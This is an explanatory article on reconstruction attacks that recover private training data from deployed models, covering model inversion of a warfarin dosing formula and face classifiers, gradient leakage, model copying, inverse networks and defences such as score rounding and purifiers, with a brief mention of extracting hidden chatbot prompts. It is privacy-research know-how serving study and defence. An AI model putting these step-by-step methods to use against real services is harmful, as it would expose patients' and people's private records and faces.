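# Black-box reconstruction attacks: recovering training data from deployed models

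## Reconstruction attacks and the three properties that make them practical

A reconstruction attack recovers private data from something its owner has published or put into service. The idea predates modern machine learning. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that someone who asks a database enough statistical questions can work out most of its individual records, even if every answer is slightly wrong. The US Census Bureau later ran a large study of how far such attacks threatened its own data. That study motivated the 2020 census's use of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can change the published figures (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025).

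Developers often release a trained model but withhold its training data, which may include faces, patient records, emails, or novels. They assume that the model won't expose the data, but a reconstruction attack tries to recover the data from the model. In the most worrying cases, the attacker needs only an ordinary account.

### What a model holds of its training data

These models consist of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed design, called the architecture, that combines the weights with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong each answer is (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient, which has one entry per weight, determines these directions. When the results are good enough, the developer stops training, fixes the weights and deploys the model.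 Users then send inputs and the model returns outputs without changing its weights, which is called inference.

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, a face classifier returns a confidence vector, which has one number for each person on its list, with the numbers adding up to one. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the picture. A language model works on text cut into words and word fragments called tokens. It produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. If every token in a fifty-token passage has a 90% chance, the model produces the exact passage only about one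 time in 200. A model that regularly reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word must therefore hold quite specific information about that passage.

Memorization is the encoding of specific training examples in a model's weights in a way that lets someone recover them. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that weights store statistical relationships rather than a separate record of each example. For some works, those relationships are strong enough that the model can generate the work again. Courts disagree about whether this makes the weights a copy. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on.

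One can put a number on memorization. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), use a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Train a model many times with a given example and many times without it, and compare:

memorization = Pr[correct on the example, trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example, trained without it]

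If models recognise an oddly lit face 95% of the time when that photograph was in the training set and 15% of the time when it was not, its memorization score is 0.80. Feldman also showed that near-best accuracy requires some memorization, so developers cannot eliminate it without losing accuracy. More training data does reduce it. In networks that Wen and colleagues trained on celebrity faces, the average score fell from 1.000 with 1,000 training images to 0.301 with 20,000. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that attackers can extract more training text from a language model when the model is larger and when the text recurs more often in the data.

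### Neighbouring attacks

Membership inference is one of several privacy attacks closely related to reconstruction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer alone can do harm. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients with an infectious disease, so confirming that someone's record was used reveals that they had the disease. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. If the record is a photograph, a reconstruction attacker has to find it among all possible arrangements of pixels, rather than check a photograph they already have.

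Attribute inference falls somewhere between the two. The attacker knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and prescriptions, and uses the model to fill in a missing field.

Recovering another user's query differs from recovering training data because the model was never trained on the query. A chatbot's input may include hidden instructions or a customer's documents, and an attacker can sometimes extract them. Vassilev and colleagues report work in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets. Someone who intercepts the confidence vector for a stranger's photograph may also try to reconstruct the photograph. The same tool can be used to reconstruct both training data and queries. For example, the inverse network of Yang and colleagues turns confidence vectors into images, whoever supplied the original, so it matters which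 images a researcher tested it on.

### Three barriers and what removes them

Three properties make a reconstruction attack practical by removing the obstacles to obtaining a company's training data: getting hold of the model, knowing enough about it, and being present at the right time.

A black-box attacker doesn't need to see the model's weights, only to send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they run through interfaces that exist for normal use.

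An attack is assumption-light if it needs little or no knowledge of the model's design, its training data or the kind of data it came from, so the attacker need not be an insider. The NIST taxonomy includes this property in its definition of black-box, but an attack that sees only a model's outputs can still require a lot of knowledge. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, ran a version of their attack that uses only the target model's output scores, yet their attacker already has every training example except one. Conversely, anybody can download an open model's weights and know almost nothing about its training data. An attacker might also have partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the public model from which the developer started, or have auxiliary data, which is their own data that resembles the private set. Wen and colleagues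 grade auxiliary data in three levels: no data, data from a similar distribution (knowing that the set contains human faces) and data from the same distribution (having other pictures of a specific person).

A post-training attack works on the finished model, so the attacker need not have contributed data, run a server or corrupted anything during training. A developer can test a model against every method known at release, but attackers can keep querying it for years, using methods developed later. This property also has degrees, ranging from an attacker who plants examples in the training data to increase memorization to one who has only a single finished model. In between are attackers who watch the training as it happens and those who compare a model's answers before and after an update.

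### The access ladder

Access varies the most, and it affects how much an attacker can learn. Suppose a company trains a face classifier on photographs of 1,000 employees and uses it to open doors. An attacker wants to know what employee 417 looks like. The table shows what the attacker gets back for a single test image, with the nearest equivalent for a language model.

| Access | Face classifier returns | Language model returns |
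|---|---|---|
| White-box | All weights and internal values; exact gradients | All weights and internal values; exact gradients |
| Full scores | 1,000 numbers, one per employee | Log probability of every possible next token |
| Top few scores | Five employees with their numbers | Log probabilities of the likeliest few tokens |
| Top score | "417, 0.62" | The chosen token and its log probability |
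| Label only | "417" | Text |

With the weights, the attacker can start from a grey square, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score for 417, adjust all the pixels at once and repeat. With only the full confidence vector, the attacker can't do that calculation but can approximate it by changing one pixel, querying again and checking whether the score went up. Testing every pixel of a 64-by-64 greyscale image this way takes 4,096 extra queries per step, though more efficient schemes need fewer. A white-box attacker needs only a single pass through the network for the same step.

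The attacker gets less guidance when the interface reveals less. If it shows only five names, the attacker can't see the score for 417 until the image already looks a good deal like 417. If it shows only the winner's score, the attacker must first find an image for which 417 wins. If it shows only the label, almost any small change to the image leaves the answer the same, so the attacker learns something only at the boundary where one name changes to another. Each reply is then one of 1,000 names, which is at most about ten bits. Real services exist at all of these levels. Salem and colleagues mention spam filters and auto-completion systems as examples that reveal no confidence values.

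Attackers lose just as much when a language model returns only text instead of log probabilities. With log probabilities, an attacker who suspects that a passage was in the training data can feed it in and add them up to get its probability, while an attacker with only text has to keep sampling until the passage appears. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, on books. For one book, a fifty-token continuation with a probability of just over 10⁻²⁷, too low for it ever to turn up in sampling, already counted as evidence of memorization because no passage in a comparable book from outside the training data scored higher.

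Wen and colleagues tested how much protection a developer gains by giving attackers less access to a model. They trained a surrogate model to imitate the target's answers, then ran white-box attacks on the surrogate. Several of the attacks, particularly the stronger ones, did worse than they had with the target's real weights, and the gap was larger for more difficult images. However, *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that black-box attacks that use an image generator can beat equivalent white-box ones. The likeliest explanation, from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), is that these black-box attacks beat earlier white-box attacks on low-resolution images, and that recent high-resolution white-box attacks would probably still do better. A narrower interface therefore means that attackers need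 more queries and recover less detail, but it is not a good reason to assume that no training data leaks.

### Gradient leakage, which needs a seat in the training

The most striking reconstruction attacks from around 2019 lack two of the three properties. They target federated learning, in which several organizations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own patients' records and sends only that to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the shared weights.

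*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can reconstruct a participant's private training data from the gradient it shares. The attacker knows the current weights W and sees the participant's gradient ∇W. The attacker makes up a random input and label, computes the gradient ∇W′ that this pair would have produced, and then adjusts the pair to shrink the distance ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖². As the gradients converge, the made-up pair approaches the real data. On four sets of small images, the average squared pixel error was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, against more than 0.2 for an earlier method. On text, the attack started from random tokens and recovered three sentences from a conference website nearly completely after 30 iterations. It needed no auxiliary data. Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to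 about 45%. Deleting the smallest entries of the gradient also stopped it, once the sender removed more than about 20% of them.

Zhu and colleagues ran their demonstration under favourable conditions, using untrained networks whose design they altered to make the mathematics smoother. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) records that others have since extended the approach to large batches and to language models. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found image reconstruction "improbable" in modern configurations, even when the gradient came from one picture. Their result covers a server that follows the rules and only studies what it receives, but not attackers who use a trained image generator.

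Either way, the attacker has to participate in training or run the server. A customer of the finished model never receives gradients computed on the private data, and once training ends there are none left to intercept.

### Where published attacks fall

Wen and colleagues sort ten image attacks by three criteria that overlap with the three properties. The first is whether training is static, with one fixed dataset, or dynamic, with new data changing the model. The second is whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. The third is whether the attacker holds no data, similar data or data from the same distribution.

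Only two of the ten attacks are black-box: the inverse network of Yang and colleagues, for static training, and Updates-Leak, for dynamic training. Updates-Leak compares a model's outputs before and after an update to work out which examples the developer added. Both attacks need auxiliary data, and Updates-Leak needs it from the same distribution as the private set. Five of the ten attacks need no data, but all five need white-box access, so none of the ten is both black-box and data-free.

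That finding covers ten representative attacks, and the wider literature has more examples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites eight papers on black-box or label-only inversion, and GAMIN, an attack from 2019, needs neither the data nor the model's design. Still, the grid gives a fair idea of where most of the effort has gone.

### What comes back, and how anyone can tell

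"Recovering training data" can refer to very different results. Many attacks on classifiers return a class average, an image that the model strongly associates with one label. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this image resembles the training images but isn't one of them. Whether that difference matters depends on the class. An average of the class "cat" doesn't show any particular cat, but each class in the door classifier is one person, so the average for employee 417 is a likeness of that employee.

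A stronger result is a particular training example, such as a single photograph, down to the person's haircut and the lamp in the background. With language models, the result can be verbatim text, which is the easiest to verify because it can be compared directly with the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who argues that if the passage is long and unusual enough, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it somewhere.

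Images cannot be checked this way, and researchers have not agreed on a substitute. Comparing pixels favours blurry images. A common alternative, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the reconstructions as a group with the training images as a group, and lower is better. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares pairs of images, and higher is better. Wen and colleagues applied both metrics to two early attacks, MI-Face and DeepDream, on a network trained on 20,000 faces. MI-Face scored better on FID (337 to 370) but much worse on SSIM (0.023 to 0.346), and both attacks produced poor images. Checking whether a second classifier recognises the results does not help much either, since MI-Face can produce what looks like random noise and still get confidence above 0.9.

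Attacks that use a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that the attacker trains on public photographs, have a worse problem, because the generator produces convincing faces whether or not they are the right ones. For one of these attacks, Revealer, the usual measure, FID, improved from 117 to 93 as the target network's training set grew from 1,000 faces to 20,000, although the network was memorizing far less. Wen and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare 1,000 real faces with six reconstructions each, one per size of training set. It chose the reconstruction from the smallest set for 349 faces and the one from the largest for 54. FID had therefore improved even though the faces had become less accurate, because they had also become more plausible.

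That does not make the recovered faces mere invention. When the attackers had to use a different collection of public images, the GAN-based attacks got only moderately worse, so some of the information must have come from the target. What a fair test needs is a baseline. Salem and colleagues describe a standard one, the attacker's advantage:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

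where the baseline is how often the attacker would succeed with prior knowledge and no model. If 90% of patients share some attribute, an attack that guesses it correctly 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

Text also needs a baseline, because language models are good at predicting sentences they have never seen. Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its next ten tokens matched the originals exactly. Matches were about 24% as common for passages outside its training data as for passages in it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses. They also re-ran a published method that searches for a short prompt able to produce a given sentence, and found that its success doesn't prove memorization. The method worked as well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long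 after the model's training data ended, as it had on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take.

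## The first model inversion attacks, 2014 and 2015

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to recover its inputs. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues first demonstrated it in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), on a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner used to prevent strokes. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke and too high a dose causes bleeding, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Much of the difference comes from two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. An international consortium had therefore collected gene variants, ages, body weights and other details from thousands of patients and fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results to predict the dose. Medical researchers often publish such a formula but keep the patient records private. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether someone with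 the formula could work out a patient's genes.

### Filling in one missing gene

The attacker wants to know one patient's VKORC1 variant, which can only be G/G, A/G or A/A. They already know the patient's age, height, weight and race, and the stable dose that doctors eventually settled on. They can query the model, and they have two kinds of statistics that studies commonly publish: how often each value of each feature occurs, and how far the model's predictions tend to miss. They try each variant in turn and give it a score:

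score(v) = err(y, f(v, x₂, …, xₜ)) × p₁(v) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₜ(xₜ)

Here v is the candidate variant, x₂ to xₜ are the known features, f(…) is the dose the model predicts from them and y is the patient's real dose. err is the likelihood of a gap that large between the two doses, and each p is how common that value is. The attacker keeps the variant with the highest score. The known features contribute the same factor to every variant's score, so when a single feature is missing, only err and p₁(v) affect the choice.

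In a hypothetical example, a patient's stable dose is 24 mg a week, and a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg.

| Variant | Predicted dose | Likelihood of the gap (1 = no gap) | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 42 mg | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| A/G | 32 mg | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A/A | 22 mg | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Without the model, the best guess is G/G, the most common variant. Three queries change the answer to A/A, although A/G is close behind.

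Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant was correct for 36% of the real patients, while the attack was correct for up to 58%. This was within about five percentage points of the accuracy of a model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than guessing.

This is attribute inference, since the attacker starts with most of the record. The attack was only about three percentage points more accurate on the 2,644 patients in the training set than on 853 patients outside it, so being in the training data added little to a patient's exposure. Most of the leak comes from the link between gene and dose, which the model was built to capture and which exposes anyone who takes the drug.

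Differential privacy reduced the leak but made dosing less safe. A parameter, ε, controls its strength, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, the attack beat guessing on VKORC1 by only five points. But in simulated clinical trials, doses from models with an ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed starting dose.

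### From one gene to a whole face

The 2014 method has to try every possible combination of values for the missing features. That takes three queries for a gene, but a small photograph of 92 by 112 pixels has 10,304 unknowns. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the attacker would have more than 10³¹⁰⁰ candidates to try. The formula also multiplies the frequencies together as if the features were independent, and an attacker can't work out which combinations of pixels make a face just from how bright each pixel usually is.

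The method can do badly even when the attacker needs only one yes-or-no answer. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried it on decision trees, which sort people by a series of simple tests. One tree was built from a survey of 16,127 Americans, and the attacker tried to work out who had watched pornographic films in the past year. The attack found only 1% of the people who had, and about 60% of those it picked out had not watched such films.

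For faces, they replaced the exhaustive search with optimization. The attacker knows a label, such as a person's name, and looks for the image x that makes the classifier most confident in it. That means minimizing the cost

c(x) = 1 − f_label(x)

where f_label(x) is the confidence for that person. The attack, called MI-Face, starts from a blank image with every pixel at zero and repeats one step:

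x_new = x − λ∇c(x)

Here the gradient ∇c(x) has one entry per pixel instead of one per weight, and λ (0.1 in the experiments) sets the step size. The attack runs for up to 5,000 steps and stops early if 100 steps pass without improvement. An attacker who has a blurred photograph of the person can use it by adding a term to the cost.

The targets were three non-convolutional classifiers trained on the AT&T face dataset, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. The simplest was softmax regression, which has one weight per pixel for each person and no hidden layers. The next was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The third was a stacked denoising autoencoder, which compresses the image through two hidden layers before classifying it.

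To test whether the reconstructions were recognizable, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five real faces, and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The classifier had not trained on the photographs of the target that workers saw. For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was among the five faces, they identified the target up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right just under 20% of the time. Reconstructions from the other two models were blurrier, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The paper also reports accuracy close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines them as those who had already answered at least 75% of their questions correctly, so the figure is partly a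 result of that selection.

It makes sense that the simplest model gave the best reconstructions of faces. Training a softmax model adds a little of each photograph of a person to that person's weights and subtracts a little of everyone else's. The weights end up as a rough picture of the person, and following the gradient from a blank image recovers it. The training set also had only 40 people, with seven photographs of each, so little else was mixed into each picture.

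### Estimating the gradient from queries

Those results came from white-box attacks. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient, using two queries for each pixel i, one with it slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker:

∂c/∂xᵢ ≈ [c(x + h·eᵢ) − c(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ is an image in which only pixel i is switched on. Against softmax regression this worked as well as the real gradient, and the faces looked identical.

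The black-box attack can be very slow because each step takes two queries for each of 10,304 pixels, or 20,608 queries in total. Fredrikson and colleagues put a query at about 70 milliseconds, so a step takes about 24 minutes. The white-box attack had needed about six steps on softmax regression, but about 3,100 on the perceptron and 4,700 on the autoencoder. At 24 minutes a step, the two larger counts would take roughly 52 and 79 days for one face, in line with their estimate of 50 to 80 days. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos, in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, later quoted the same range for the 2015 attack in general, but it applies only to the perceptron and the autoencoder. The black-box attack on softmax regression took about a minute, which is too short to include any network delay.

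### Copying the model first

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by building a copy of the model and inverting the copy locally. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested this on the same softmax face model. The attacker sends a batch of inputs chosen in advance and records the confidence scores. Each reply gives a set of equations whose only unknowns are the model's weights. The attacker then adjusts the copy's weights until its scores match the recorded ones.

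The face model had 412,160 unknown weights, and 41,216 queries were enough to produce a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by around 0.001. White-box inversion of the copy then gave faces that looked the same as those from the real model. The queries would take less than an hour, and solving the equations took ten hours. The direct black-box attack needs about 20,600 queries per face by the paper's count, or around 800,000 for all 40 people. That count assumes only one gradient estimate per face, so the real saving from copying is probably larger. On the paper's figures, copying takes twice as many queries as the direct attack for a single face, so it saves queries only when the attacker wants several faces.

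Copying the model requires a service that returns confidence scores and an attacker who knows the model type or can guess it from a short list and test each guess. The model also has to be small enough to copy. The 3,000-unit perceptron has about 31 million weights, so even one query per weight would mean 31 million queries. *GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) later combined the two stages by training the copy and an image generator together.

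### Rounding the scores

Since the attack depends on tiny changes in confidence, Fredrikson and colleagues tried hiding them by rounding the softmax model's scores before returning them. When they ran the black-box attack again with scores rounded to the nearest 0.05, it no longer produced a recognizable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image.

Changing one pixel out of 10,304 barely affects the confidence. After rounding, the queries before and after the change usually return the same number, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell how to change the pixel. A blank image probably makes this worse, because a model that spreads its confidence evenly over 40 people gives each 0.025, which rounds to zero.

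Rounding confidence scores is easy to apply and leaves the predicted name unchanged in most cases, but the evidence for it is thin. It was tested on only one model, and not against an attacker who adapts, for instance by changing many pixels at once. Rounding is also less effective against model copying. In experiments on other softmax models, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Neither study tried copying a model whose scores were rounded as coarsely as 0.05, and later attacks work without any scores.

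### Confident images of nothing

CNNs were a much bigger obstacle for MI-Face than rounding. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) tested the attack on a CNN trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. It failed to produce clear digits, although it worked on perceptrons. The test used exact gradients, so estimation error could not explain the failure. In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran the attack against three deep face-recognition networks trained on 1,000 people. A separate classifier, 96% accurate on real photographs of those people, recognized the right person in 0% of the reconstructions. Yet the target networks assigned these meaningless patterns to the right person every time.

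The attack had therefore met its objective, but a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that an image is recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had shown this a year before the face attack, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They took random images, altered them at random and kept the changes that raised a CNN's confidence. Within 50 rounds, the network classified the images as digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits. When they trained networks to reject such images, the same search found new ones.

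A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, and a few distinctive features are often enough. One image that Nguyen and colleagues produced for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Repeating a feature often raised the classifier's confidence further, even when no real object would have so many copies of it. Dionysiou and colleagues explain the same problem by noting that a classifier has to assign every possible arrangement of pixels to some class, so each class covers huge regions that contain no natural images. Real photographs of a person occupy a tiny part of the space assigned to that person's class. An attacker who starts from a blank image and follows the gradient will usually reach high confidence long before getting near that part.

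The information is still in the network, however. Zhang and colleagues repeated their white-box attack but searched only among images from a generator trained on public photographs of other people. The separate classifier recognized the right person in 28% to 46% of these reconstructions, depending on the network, compared with 0% for a method that used the public photographs without the target network. Pixel search alone had used no knowledge of what faces look like. The 2015 attack added a little when it targeted the autoencoder, by denoising and sharpening the image at each step. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) argue in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* that such hand-made rules are too simple for large networks, and that the attacker should learn from real photographs instead.

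## An inverse network trained on public photographs, 2019

In February 2019, Yang and colleagues replaced the pixel search of the 2015 face attack with a second neural network, which takes a confidence vector as input and produces an image. It is called an inverse network because it does the reverse of what the classifier does. They trained it on public photographs of other people and used only query answers from the target. *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a conference version with a fourth author, followed later that year.

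Computer vision researchers had already built inverse networks to study how much of an image a classifier preserves, and had trained them on the classifier's own training data. An attacker doesn't have that data, so the question was whether training on other photographs would work.

### Training the inverse

The attacker needs query access that returns scores, the image format the target accepts, and many photographs of the same general kind as the private ones. They do not need the target's design, its weights or any of its training data. If they don't know how many people the target recognizes, they can send it enough photographs and count the different labels that come back. Yang and colleagues tried this with photographs of strangers and counted 530 people, the correct number.

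The attack has four steps:

1. Collect auxiliary photographs and convert them to the target's format.
2. Send each one to the target and record its confidence vector.
3. Train the inverse network on these pairs, with the vector as the input and the photograph as the right answer.
4. Give the trained network the confidence vector of a photograph that the attacker does not have. Its output is the reconstruction.

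Training adjusts the inverse network G to minimize

average over auxiliary photographs a of ‖G(truncₘ(F(a))) − a‖²

where F(a) is the target's confidence vector for photograph a, truncₘ keeps the m largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ‖…‖² is the squared difference between the two images. Only G changes during training, so the attacker never needs a gradient from the target.

The use of the squared difference explains many of the results. If several photographs have the same vector, G has to give the same output for all of them, and the output with the smallest squared error is their average. The image is therefore specific when few photographs share a vector, but blurred and typical when many do.

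Most of the detail is in the small scores. If a photograph of employee 417 gets a score of 0.97 for 417, the remaining 0.03 is spread over the other 999 employees in a pattern that can change with head angle, lighting and expression. These differences are tiny as probabilities, so Yang and colleagues first took the logarithm of each score and added a constant that they tuned during training. Scores of 0.01 and 0.0001 are less than 0.01 apart, but their natural logarithms are −4.6 and −9.2.

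### Faces, digits and unrelated pictures

The main target was a CNN that Yang and colleagues trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. They had 48,579 pictures of 530 people and reduced each picture to 64-by-64 greyscale. They trained the CNN on 80% of the pictures, and it classified 85.7% of the rest correctly. The auxiliary faces came from CelebA, a larger celebrity collection. After removing 296 people who also appeared in FaceScrub, they had 195,727 photographs of 9,881 people.

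They ran a similar test on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They trained the target on five of the ten digits and gave the attacker images of only the other five. For both targets, they also tried auxiliary data closer to the private set and data unrelated to it.

| Auxiliary data | For the face classifier | For the digit classifier | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Other photographs of the same 530 people | Other images of the same digits | Best |
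| Generic | CelebA, with no shared people | The five digits the target had not learned | Less exact, still recognizable |
| Unrelated | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | Poor |

Yang and colleagues presented these comparisons as pictures, without numerical measures of quality. The digits are the most informative case because the inverse network drew fairly accurate 5s, 6s, 7s and 9s without having trained on any, so it was not just returning the nearest auxiliary image. It had presumably learned how strokes affect the target's scores and could combine strokes in new ways.

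With unrelated auxiliary data, the attack runs into the same problem as pixel search. Dionysiou and colleagues attacked a digit classifier using pictures of clothing. The resulting images looked nothing like digits, yet the target gave the intended digit a confidence of between 0.26 and 0.86. The attacker therefore needs to know very little about the target's design, but must know what kind of pictures resemble its training data and be able to find many of them. GAMIN, from later in 2019, was designed to work without auxiliary data.

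### Fewer scores, and a face for each name

Suppose a five-class model gives scores of 0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.09, but the service returns only the two largest. Truncation with m = 2 leaves the attacker with (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). Earlier inverse networks, trained on complete vectors, produced meaningless images when most of the scores were missing. Yang and colleagues solved this by truncating the auxiliary vectors in the same way before training, so the network learned to reconstruct images from only the scores returned, whether two or ten.

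With 10 of the 530 scores, the method still produced recognizable but more generic faces. For one original photograph of a person seen from the side, the network drew the person from the front when it had 10 or 50 scores and from the side when it had 100. Averaging would produce this result, since many more photographs share the same ten scores than the same hundred, and most of those that share the ten are frontal.

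Yang and colleagues trained target classifiers to recognize 10, 50, 100 and 530 people, and gave the attacker the score for every person. Reconstructions became more accurate as the number of people grew, so a classifier with more classes reveals more about each photograph it scores.

At the other extreme, the attacker keeps only the top label and its score for each auxiliary photograph. After training, they give the network a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the person they want to reconstruct and a 0 for everyone else. The network outputs a typical face for that person. The attacker can write this vector themselves, so the attack doesn't depend on anything leaked from a victim. Against the FaceScrub CNN, where the 2015 attack failed again, the inverse network produced clear faces, and Yang and colleagues considered features such as beards true to the person. All the faces looked forward,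 although the target model's training photographs showed people from many angles.

### How close the images were

Yang and colleagues reported losses for one experiment, in which they trained the target model on half of the data and reconstructed images from the other half.

| How the inverse network trained | Loss on faces | Loss on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, using the target's own training data | 0.1072 | 0.3120 |
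| Jointly with the target | 0.0085 | 0.0197 |
| Black-box, using the target's training data plus CelebA | 0.0083 | not reported |

In the joint version, the attacker is a dishonest developer who trains the classifier and the inverse network together, so that the scores preserve as much of each image as possible. Joint training lowered the face classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. This is not a post-training attack, and it is meant to recover the photographs that customers will submit later rather than the training data, which the developer already has.

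The black-box losses in the first row are poor, but they come from an inverse network trained on the target's private data, not on public photographs. If the losses are averages per pixel, the one for digits is higher than the loss for a plain mid-grey square, which is at most 0.25. Adding CelebA cut the loss on faces to about a thirteenth. The most likely reason is that a classifier is unusually confident about images it trained on, so an inverse network trained only on the output vectors for those images does badly on the less confident vectors of new photographs. Vectors from public photographs of strangers are better training data.

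*Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack on a FaceScrub classifier and reported a mean squared error of 0.0114 for CelebA alone. A typical pixel was therefore off by about 11% of the range from black to white.

### Queries and time

Dionysiou and colleagues later gave figures of 244,306 queries and about 12 hours for the 2019 attack, on a workstation with two graphics processors. The number of queries seems too high. It is the sum of the 195,727 CelebA photographs and the 48,579 from FaceScrub, the target's own dataset, which a real attacker would not have. With CelebA alone, the attack takes one query per photograph, or 195,727 queries.

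A service might still notice that much traffic, but the attacker has to send it only once. The queries cover all 530 people, at about 370 each, whereas the black-box version of the 2015 attack needed 20,608 queries for a single step towards a single face. Once the inverse network is trained, reconstructing each new image takes one pass through it. Yang and colleagues cite about 5 milliseconds for an earlier network of this type, compared with 6 seconds for a method that optimizes each image separately.

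The attacker may not need so many photographs. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), an inverse network trained on as few as 100 images did better than a white-box attack that had no auxiliary data, and it worked on classes missing from those images. However, that attacker intercepts signals inside a network split between a user's device and a server. These signals can contain much more information about the image than a list of class scores, so the result may not apply to an attacker who sees only the scores.

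### Making the scores less informative

The 2019 paper did not test a defence, but the 2020 paper, by the same lead author, added a small network called a purifier between the classifier and the user. The purifier rewrites each confidence vector to look more like other vectors and is designed to keep the predicted label the same. More photographs then share nearly the same vector, so the inverse network produces a blurrier average of them. The reconstruction error on FaceScrub rose from 0.0114 to about 0.045, or from 11% to 21% for a typical pixel, while the classifier lost only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A later design, in *Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), gave almost the same error, 0.0454.

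Returning only the label, or adding random noise to the scores, also weakened the attack, but users then lost the information in the scores. Two defences against membership inference, MemGuard and Min-Max, had little effect.

None of these tests covered the one-hot attack. *Purifier* explicitly excludes attacks that infer what a whole class looks like. A purifier that preserves the predicted labels probably does little against an attacker who needs only the top label and its score.

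### An input is not a training example

In the main scenario, which Yang and colleagues call data reconstruction, the attacker already has the confidence vector of the victim's photograph. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it when people post their results from face-rating apps on social media. Dionysiou and colleagues call assuming this access "a rather strong assumption".

Recovering training data requires a stronger assumption. An attacker cannot get the score vector of a private training photograph by querying the target, because they would need the photograph to make the query. Someone else has to run the photograph through the trained model and reveal the scores. The attack works the same way if a customer does this with a photograph the target never trained on.

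The attack also seems to work about as well on photographs the classifier had not trained on as on those it had. The 2019 paper shows reconstructions of training and test photographs side by side but reports losses only for test photographs. The 2020 paper's error of 0.0114 combines the two groups, and about four-fifths of the photographs were training examples. The same paper gives an error of 0.0116 for photographs the classifier had not trained on, with MemGuard switched on. MemGuard barely affects this attack, so the two figures are roughly comparable. If training photographs were much easier to recover, the combined error should have been clearly lower.

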